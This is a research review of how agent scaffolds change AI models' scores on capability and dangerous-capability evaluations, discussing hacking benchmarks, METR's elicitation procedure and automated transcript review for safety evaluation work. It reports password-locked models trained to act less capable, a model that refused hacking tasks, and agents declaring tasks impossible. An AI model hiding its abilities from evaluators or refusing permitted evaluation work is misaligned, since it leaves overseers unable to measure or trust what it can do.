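The defect makes the size of the Claude gaps uncertain. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which caused 314 runs to fail. All were Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Opus's gap in the planner-actor-rater scaffold would be 14 points if it had failed every question the defect interrupted there, and 31 points if it had solved them all. Even the 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 6 to 22 points.

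The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two each had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores in the two scaffolds with the same tools differ by about one point, so its 28-point gap may come more from the tools than from the planning. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per run, compared with about nine and six in the other scaffolds. The extra calls could reflect poor planning, but operating a browser also takes many small actions.

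Finally, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although the registered plan called for it to be on. A model that reasons at length may plan without being told to, and a planning scaffold would then add less.

### Price and accuracy on a public leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the accuracy and cost of many models on nine sets of agent tasks, usually with two or three scaffolds per set. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed these data in *Just a Wrapper?*, mostly by comparing a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for the task set. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, another task set, it helped some models and hurt others.

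The researchers also asked whether the model or the scaffold better explains the differences in performance at a given price. They began with a regression of the form

log-odds of success = constant + b × log(price) + task-set effect

The initial fit explained about 52% of the variation, after adjustment for the number of terms. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

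That result is weaker evidence about capability than it may appear. Strong models usually cost more, so holding price fixed probably removes part of what the model contributes. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one task set, which makes their effects hard to separate from that set's peculiarities. And they were usually compared with a single scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would have given different results.

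### Small differences between coding agents

Comparisons of coding agents have mostly found smaller gaps. In Vats and Golev's experiment with 50 command-line tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With one run per combination, even the eight-point gap was at the edge of statistical significance.

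The scaffolds differed far more in how much text the models processed. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. The number of turns was similar, so most of the difference must come from the amount of text in each turn. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens lets an attacker with a fixed budget make more attempts, so two scaffolds with the same single-attempt score can pose different risks. The increase in attempts may be smaller than 40-fold, because providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

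Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. A typical repeat changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

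If 13% of outcomes change at random between runs, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds will differ by about six points on average in a 50-task test. So gaps of two and eight points, like those Vats and Golev found, are unsurprising even if the scaffolds are equally good.

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on up to 445 other tasks, enough to detect smaller effects. In eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than five points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Thirty-four runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but less than two points higher on the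 larger set.

Liu and Han also turned off reasoning in one model. Its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two to three points in the other scaffolds. The gaps Starace found might therefore have been quite different with reasoning on.

### Bias and sycophancy

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found even smaller average effects, but it tested how models tend to answer rather than what they can do. The study scored 60,112 responses from six models to questions about social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds.

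ReAct and a scaffold that adds a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. A third scaffold, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold usually left the multiple-choice options out of the parts, so the model was in effect answering a different kind of question. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of test explained 15.1%.

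These tests made little use of the scaffolds. Most questions were multiple choice, and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A model cannot begin a hacking test unless it can operate a tool, so a scaffold's small effect on sycophancy is poor evidence that its effect on hacking is small.

Averages across models also hide large differences between them. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that splits questions lowered the share of safe answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A developer making an inability claim about a model needs to know the scaffold's effect on that model.

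### When the average stays the same but the solved tasks change

An average over tasks can also be misleading. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a statistical model to analyse 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In simplified form, it splits the chance of success on a task into six parts:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + task + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + (model × scaffold)

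The scaffold term measures the scaffold's general quality, and the scaffold × task term measures how well the scaffold suits a particular task. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold × task term varies more than the model × task term. A different scaffold can therefore change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score.

This matters because an attacker does not have to use the same scaffold for everything. Let fᵢ(m, s) be the chance that model m solves task i in scaffold s. Then

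max over s of [average over i of fᵢ(m, s)] ≤ average over i of [max over s of fᵢ(m, s)]

The left-hand side is the best average score that any single scaffold achieves, which a developer normally compares with the threshold. The right-hand side is the score with the best scaffold for each task. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts can do at least that well by trying every scaffold in turn.

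Suppose Model X solves 12 of its 40 tasks, or 30%, in each of two scaffolds. If it solves the same 12 in both, an attacker gains nothing from having the second scaffold. If the two sets don't overlap, an attacker with both scaffolds can solve 24 tasks, which is above the threshold of 20. If one particular success would be enough to cause a disaster, such as a working attack on a power grid, the risk depends on whether the model can achieve it in any available scaffold.

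The evidence that scaffolds have their own specialities is mixed. Most task sets in the leaderboard data had only two or three scaffolds, and few runs were repeated. Liu and Han, who did repeat their runs, looked at tasks on which two scaffolds got different results both times. The same scaffold did better both times in five cases, and the better scaffold changed in seven, about what chance would produce. Their check covered only two models and three coding scaffolds, so scaffolds that differ more might still have specialities.

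Extra attempts with a single scaffold also add solved tasks, as happened in the repeated Codex runs on the XBOW hacking challenges. An evaluator who combines the results of two scaffolds should therefore compare the total with the combined results of two runs of the same scaffold before crediting the second scaffold with the gain.

The choice of scaffold can also change which of two models looks stronger. Hardy and colleagues measured how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 for web-browsing tasks to 0.85 for tasks about reproducing scientific results, with wide uncertainty. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of GAIA, two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed.

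Whether an older public model scores as high as a new one may depend on the scaffold. This is a problem for a developer who cites equal scores to argue that the new model adds little danger. Testing more tasks would barely help, because the uncertainty about the scaffold would remain. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

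### Why the studies disagree

The type of task is part of the explanation. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold and its fit with the model for about 24%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest. But on questions about patient histories too long for the context window, the scaffold's share was 40%, presumably because the scaffold strongly affects how a model finds information in so much text. In Gringras's tests, the whole question fits in a single prompt.

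Scaffolds also differ in how reliably they work. On two of the four kinds of medical task, scores differed mainly because some scaffolds produced answers less often than others, with the share of runs that gave an answer differing by up to 54 points. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only two to six points. Liu and Han cite a similar coding case, in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap that large mostly reflects a broken connection rather than a better way of organising the model's work.

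A scaffold can make little difference when a model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. In Vats and Golev's test, the six security tasks were so hard that each scaffold succeeded only once or twice in 12 runs. Those results can't show whether the scaffolds would differ on easier security tasks.

Scores also depend on how much a scaffold has been tuned. The teams behind commercial coding agents have already fixed many of the faults that make a scaffold bad. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one such scaffold brought no significant gain with the same model. Research scaffolds may have been tuned much less, and the amount of tuning can vary from model to model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task length, and less on the others.

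Some large gaps may be mostly due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found gaps of up to 27 points between scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks. None of the gaps was statistically significant. All three models did worst in ReAct, which is some evidence of a real effect, but ReAct was among the best scaffolds in Palisade's hacking tests.

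### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. These results seem to support the idea that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. If so, an imperfect scaffold would become less of a problem over time.

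Some narrowing is inevitable near the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve. But the odds of success (successes per failure) also differed less between scaffolds. The odds in the best scaffold were about 2.3 times those in the worst for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.3 times for the Opus models. The comparison is rough because it covers fewer scaffolds for the Opus models and treats two different models as one. The scaffolds may also have improved in the meantime.

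Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold and tested this directly. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest. Starace concluded that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

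The difference in tools weakens this conclusion. When I compare only the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions are 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which fits the prediction. Gemini does not fit it. It scored highest of any model on these questions, yet its scores in the two scaffolds still differed by 11 points.

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably remain at least as important as they are now. They consider it possible, but less likely, that future models will build whatever tools they need and make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. They note that the leaderboard data cover too short a period to settle the question.

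A trend on old tasks is of limited use for showing that a model lacks a capability. As models improve, evaluators move to harder tests, where a scaffold again has room to help. If changing the scaffold makes little difference to scores on tasks a model has mastered, that is therefore weak evidence about tasks at the edge of its ability, and it is performance on those harder tasks that determines whether the model crosses a threshold.

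### What the comparisons imply for dangerous capabilities

Few of these studies tested dangerous capabilities. The more direct evidence comes from the hacking tests, in which GPT-4o solved far more InterCode-CTF tasks after Palisade's repairs and GPT-5 solved more XBOW challenges in Codex than in Pi. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report, acknowledges the scaffold's effect but does not measure it. It says that the score on its test of 50 capture-the-flag challenges reflects the scaffold as much as the model, and that a stronger scaffold could raise the score materially.

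Judging by the coding results, if Model X's scaffold is a mature product and the logs show no obvious faults, switching to another mature product will probably change the score by only a few points. That would leave most of the 20-point margin between the score and the threshold, but it could use up the five points that remain after allowing for chance.

A developer cannot rely only on the usual difference between scaffolds being small, because there are exceptions. In the medical tests, GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the browser tasks in Codex and 26% of them in Claude Code. Both are mature products, and an evaluator who had used only Codex would have recorded that the model could not do any of the tasks. A claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold for the best scaffold the threat actor could obtain, so one such exception can refute it, however small the usual difference is.

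The comparisons also leave out many scaffolds that an attacker might use. Most of the comparisons cover general-purpose agents or scaffolds built for harmless tasks, and none includes an attack layer such as Incalmo, which turned most of Claude Sonnet 4's failures into successes.

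## Why the best scaffold differs from model to model

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed every browser task in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but not in Claude Code, a competitor's product. How much of a model's capability a scaffold brings out depends on how well the two fit together, which evaluators can rarely predict.

### How models and scaffolds become matched

Developers train many models to work as agents, and this training requires a scaffold. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models that learned by attempting tasks in the same scaffold the developer provides to customers, with the same tools and message format. Such a model has been trained on one scaffold's commands and error messages, so in another scaffold it may request a tool that doesn't exist or write commands in a format the parser can't read.

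A model can perform much worse outside its usual scaffold. According to *Orchard* (2026), the coding model OpenSWE-32B solved 62.4% of its tasks in its usual scaffold (OpenHands), 54.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. An evaluator who used only Kimi-CLI would have badly underestimated the model's coding ability.

Models with broader training seem to depend less on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from a single scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Laguna's developer also trained on runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reports that this helped in internal tests. Such training reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. In *Harness-S* (2026), a small model trained on several variants of its main scaffold did better in Claude Code than models with other training, but still worse than in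 its main scaffold.

A scaffold's instructions can also suit some models and not others. Detailed guidance that helps a weak model may keep a stronger one from using a better approach of its own. Instructions written for interactive use may lead a model to expect a user when none is present, as GPT-5 did in Codex.

However, some improvements help almost any model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), software repeatedly revised a scaffold to suit GPT-5.4. The revised scaffold also raised scores in five other configurations, by 2.3 to 10.1 points, and models from other families gained the most. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.0% with a bare command line and 73.8% with a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three versions of a scaffold for *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and every model did best in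 the most complete version. GLM-5.1 gained 13 points over the minimal version, and the other two models gained 8.5 each.

Those experiments compared a basic scaffold with an improved one. The best of several mature scaffolds depends more on the model. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hardest coding tasks, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each came first with two of the seven models, and two of these scaffolds tied for first on the seventh model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scaffolds on six sets of tasks and also found that their ranking changed with the model and the tasks, although OpenCode did best on average.

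### METR's comparison of February 2026

METR normally tests models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that this understated what the models could do, so METR compared the two scaffolds with native ones. It measured each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

| Model | Native scaffold | METR's scaffold | Bootstrap samples in which the native scaffold won |
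|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

A researcher makes a bootstrap sample by drawing at random from the collected results, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the outcome. If one scaffold were clearly better, it would win in nearly all the samples. Claude Code and ReAct were about even, while the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe without reaching statistical significance. The percentages of samples won show how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much, so they don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

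METR checked whether it had put the native scaffolds at a disadvantage. It inspected tasks on which they did much worse than METR's own scaffolds and re-scored correct answers that the grader had wrongly rejected. It also checked the token budget, which was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

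The transcripts contained some avoidable failures. GPT-5 made offers to an absent user, and Opus 4.5 was reluctant to abandon a plan. In several runs of a task that limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 also used up most of the queries with an automated script without printing the results. METR reports these mistakes only for the native scaffolds, so we can't tell whether ReAct or Triframe would have prevented them.

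METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve the native scaffolds' results. It also acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does. But METR had earlier tried the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds.

According to a footnote, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. This means METR compared each model's native scaffold with whichever of METR's own scaffolds seemed to suit that model. An evaluator who used the same general scaffold for both models would probably have underestimated one of them.

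### Where the native scaffold won

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team first ran all models in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported much better results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which the team then confirmed.

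| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. In Claude Code, it scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.1.

The team also corrected grading errors on eight tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. The 42% in CORE-Agent dates from before these corrections, so isolating the scaffold's effect means comparing it with the earlier 78% in Claude Code. Many of the errors affected correct solutions that weaker agents seldom reached, so they went unnoticed while the best agents scored about 20%.

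The team suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may limit stronger models. That tuning can't fully explain the pattern, since the earlier Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points. In METR's tests, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, which suggests that CORE-Agent was an unusually poor match for Opus 4.5. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would help settle the question.

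Opus 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in the standard scaffold (45.9%) on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard reports the lower score with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point gap. But the two scores come from different groups, and Quesma (2026) lists the higher one as self-reported. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a collection of published scores, includes a run of Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent that scored 51.6%. If that run is comparable, settings other than the scaffold could account for more than half of the gap.

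Other native scaffolds have had smaller leads. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Claude Code and 30% in mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher with Claude Code on 391 coding tasks, but no higher on the 45 hardest.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

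The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to explore without instructions. ARC Prize runs the test and scores agents on how efficiently they complete the games compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and with *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. Turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

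OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself. In September, it tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on games it does not publish. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

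| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the better figure for comparing it with other models, because that harness gives every model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The AI safety organisation CAIS runs all models in one scaffold for the same reason, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But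 a shared scaffold can still favour some models. A model that relies heavily on its earlier reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that keeps good notes.

The 99.9% score is the right one for judging a claim that a model lacks a capability, because such a claim needs an upper bound on what the model can do. As TNW notes, the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so a threat actor could use them too. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the threshold were 80%. The model would score 17 points below the threshold with the Standard harness, but its score with the Provider Adapter would refute the claim of inability, and at a lower cost.

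The Standard column also shows a weakness in a common check on elicitation, which is to add resources until the score stops improving. A plateau is evidence only about the limit of the scaffold being used. From medium effort upwards, the gain from each step shrank from 16 points to 4.5 and then 3.4. A developer could have taken this as a sign that Astra was near its limit, when a different scaffold would have added another 37 points.

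These games require an agent to remember what it has learned over many moves, so losing its earlier reasoning is especially harmful. The gap may be smaller on other kinds of task, and might be much smaller on a short hacking challenge.

The best scaffold may also come from someone other than the model's developer. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in the Standard harness, while Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports that the same model scored 99.95% in that scaffold. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a scaffold from Nvidia.

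### Running several scaffolds and taking the best

No scaffold is reliably best, so a developer who wants an upper bound should run each model in several scaffolds and use the highest score. These should include the native scaffold, with the provider's context management turned on, and at least one general scaffold with a different design.

Taking the highest score introduces *selection bias*. Scores vary by chance between runs, and the highest of several is likely to be one that got lucky. If k scaffolds are equally good and their chance errors are independent, then approximately

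expected highest score = true success rate + c × σ

where σ is the typical variation of a single score, and c is about 0.56 for two scaffolds, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. If 13% of outcomes change when a run is repeated, as in Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks, σ is about four percentage points for a test of 40 tasks. The highest score would then be too high by about two points with two scaffolds, four with four and six with eight.

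This error makes an inability claim more cautious. If Model X's true success rate is 30% in each of four scaffolds, its highest score will average about 34%, still well below the 50% threshold. But a model with a true rate of 46% would reach about 50%, and the developer might add unnecessary safeguards.

The bias can be harmful when a developer compares models. The developer might argue that a new model adds little danger because an older public model scores just as high. But if the developer tried eight scaffolds with the older model and only one with the new model, the older model's score would be inflated, and the new model could look like a smaller advance than it is. The developer should try the same number of scaffolds with each model.

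Choosing the scaffold on a development set removes most of the bias. METR chooses among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other scaffolds on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

But a small development set can lead to the wrong choice. With 20 tasks and the same 13% of outcomes changing by chance, a scaffold that is truly five points better would be chosen only about three times in four, if a coin toss settles ties. In the other cases, the final score would fairly measure the second-best scaffold instead of the best one. When the leading scaffolds are close, a developer making an inability claim can run two or three of them on the test set and use the highest score, accepting a small upward bias.

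The cost of trying several scaffolds depends mainly on the test. A run of Codex through all the XBOW hacking challenges cost about $28, so trying several is cheap. The 12 ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table cost about $360,000 in total. METR's procedure involves about 1,000 runs per model and usually takes at least one to two weeks, so repeating it in full for every scaffold would be expensive. Cost also varies between scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number of tasks solved.

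Sometimes extra scaffolds don't raise the score. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models each attempted 58 chains of coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent and three other scaffolds. None of the other scaffolds raised any model's score above its mini-SWE-agent score, and in five of the 12 comparisons the score was significantly lower. For a developer making an inability claim, the extra tests are still worth their cost, because such a result is direct evidence that switching to those scaffolds would not close the gap to the threshold.

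## Telling scaffold failures from model failures

Even in the best of several scaffolds, a model usually fails some tasks, and a developer who claims the model lacks a dangerous capability has to work out which failures the scaffold caused. In March 2024, METR published guidelines that advise evaluators to do a moderate amount of elicitation, study why the agent still fails, and correct the score for failures that someone else could easily fix. METR described its advice as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether its categories of failure are distinct and behave as expected.

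### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at a minimum let the model reason, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context window.
2. Run the agent on the development set and sort the main causes of failure into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.
3. Fix the spurious failures, and try to fix the others by training the model or improving the scaffold.
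4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no spurious failures remain. The evaluators must also have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing.
5. Run the agent on the test set. If a spurious failure remains, fix it and re-run the task, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

Evaluators count real failures on the test set as failures. They can also count trade-offs as failures after working on the most important ones during development, or they can fix trade-offs during the test, as they would spurious failures.

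Counting a spurious failure as a success takes the least work. It is also the most cautious option when claiming that a model lacks a capability, since it can only make the score too high. Re-running the task is more accurate, because the agent may still fail for another reason.

### Sorting the failures

| Category | How to recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it and works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of its token budget left |
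| Real | It has no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the run |
| Trade-off | It is easy to fix on this task, but the fix may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens; the browser tool misreads certain websites |

METR always classes a failure as spurious if a bug in the agent, the task or the test equipment caused it. A failure caused by a bad habit of the model's is spurious if the habit consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. For example, if an agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a line in the prompt may correct it. If the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the tokens it needs, a line in the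 prompt won't help, and METR classes the failure as real. Not knowing today's date is a spurious failure, but not knowing a fact that matters for only one task is a real one.

In the earlier example, Model X searches for the configuration file that holds a flag. The scaffold cuts off the file listing after 200 lines, before the file's name appears, and the model gives up.

The evaluator first checks for a bug. If someone set the limit to 200 by mistake, the failure is spurious. If the limit was deliberate, the category depends on which fix the evaluator thinks of. Returning the whole listing would solve this task but fill the context window on others, so the failure would be a trade-off. If the evaluator instead thinks of adding a note on how to read the rest, the failure would be spurious, because the note would help on nearly every task.

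The evaluators add the note and re-run the task. Model X now finds the file, which contains an encrypted password, and tries to decrypt it with the wrong method. The evaluators have already tried and failed to correct such mistakes on the development set with better prompts and more training, so they class this failure as real and still count the run as failed.

These decisions can determine whether the inability claim holds. Eight of Model X's 28 failed runs had their output cut off in this way. If the evaluators count all eight as real failures, the score stays at 12 out of 40. If they count them as successes, the score reaches the threshold of 20. If they re-run the eight and the model solves five, the score is 17.

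### Checking the evaluators' work

METR also recommends checking the whole procedure. An agent should solve nearly all the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. If it fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor, and if it solves some very hard ones, it may have guessed. Scores that vary widely on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a tool sometimes crashes.

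A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may be a sign of *overfitting*, tuning the agent so closely to the development tasks that the gains don't carry over to others. Suppose Model X initially scores 30% on both sets, and tuning raises its scores to 65% on the development set and 35% on the test set. Since the sets seemed equally hard at first, overfitting probably explains much of the gap. Tuning can also lower the test score, for instance if the prompt includes instructions to look where the development tasks kept their flags. METR therefore suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development set. A claim that the model lacks a capability has to be based on the higher of the two test scores.

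Evaluators can test the procedure by applying it to a reference model whose ability they know. A score well below that ability suggests that the procedure elicits too little of it. They can also use a *password-locked* model, which is trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it. METR did not think this test needed to be compulsory.

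The evaluators summarize why each run failed, and a third-party reviewer can compare the summary with the transcript. The reviewer checks that no spurious failures remain and that the evaluators had an acceptable reason for not fixing the other failures. One acceptable reason is that a failure never appeared on the development set. This leaves a loophole, because evaluators who use a small development set may not see some common failures there and so never have to try to fix them.

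Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and that their safety buffer is large enough. They only have to rule out known methods that would predictably bring a large gain, not the possibility that another team might try 100 ideas and find one that works. Palisade's repairs to the InterCode-CTF scaffold are the kind of improvement they should rule out. METR suggests testing the declaration later by having another team try to raise the score.

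METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, but acknowledged that finding and correcting failures during the test could take a lot of work. Misclassifying failures can also make the estimate too high or too low.

### Reading transcripts with software

Evaluators now use software to help read the transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times in a ReAct scaffold. Staff read a sample of the failures, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and had a language model label the messages in some of them.

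One model, called B4, refused the task in about 30% of its runs. It usually entered its refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The refusals were counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

The effect on an inability claim can be large. If a model succeeds in a share p of all runs and refuses in a share r, its success rate when it actually tries is

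p / (1 − r)

With p and r both at 30%, that rate is about 43%. If the model would have succeeded in every run it refused, its score would be p + r, or 60%. A developer with a 50% threshold therefore has to stop the model from refusing and run those tasks again.

The review also found that three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold required a tool call in every message. They often declared the task impossible or asked an absent user for help. UK AISI thinks different prompts might raise the rate, but it did not test this.

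In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used software to review 1,634 transcripts from three sets of tasks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The share of failures caused by these obstacles may be much smaller, because an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail for another reason. On two of the task sets, almost every run contained a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task.

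A scaffold fault can also look like a model's inability to follow instructions. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the task instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer.

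*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared automated reviewers with people. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the tool failures that people confirmed, but its error rates imply that about five in six of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17%. Both estimates are very uncertain because people confirmed few tool failures. The automated reviewers may have done badly because failed commands are common and because they did not know what the test's designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately leaves out software that the agent has to install.

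I calculate from these error rates that clear tool failures occurred in about 3% to 6% of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues report a much higher figure, 40%, but it covers only failed tasks and includes obstacles that may not have affected the result.

Mohl and colleagues also found scoring faults. When the expected answer to a CORE-Bench question was "blue", the grader rejected "light blue". Transcript review can miss such faults, because the transcript may not show how the grader works.

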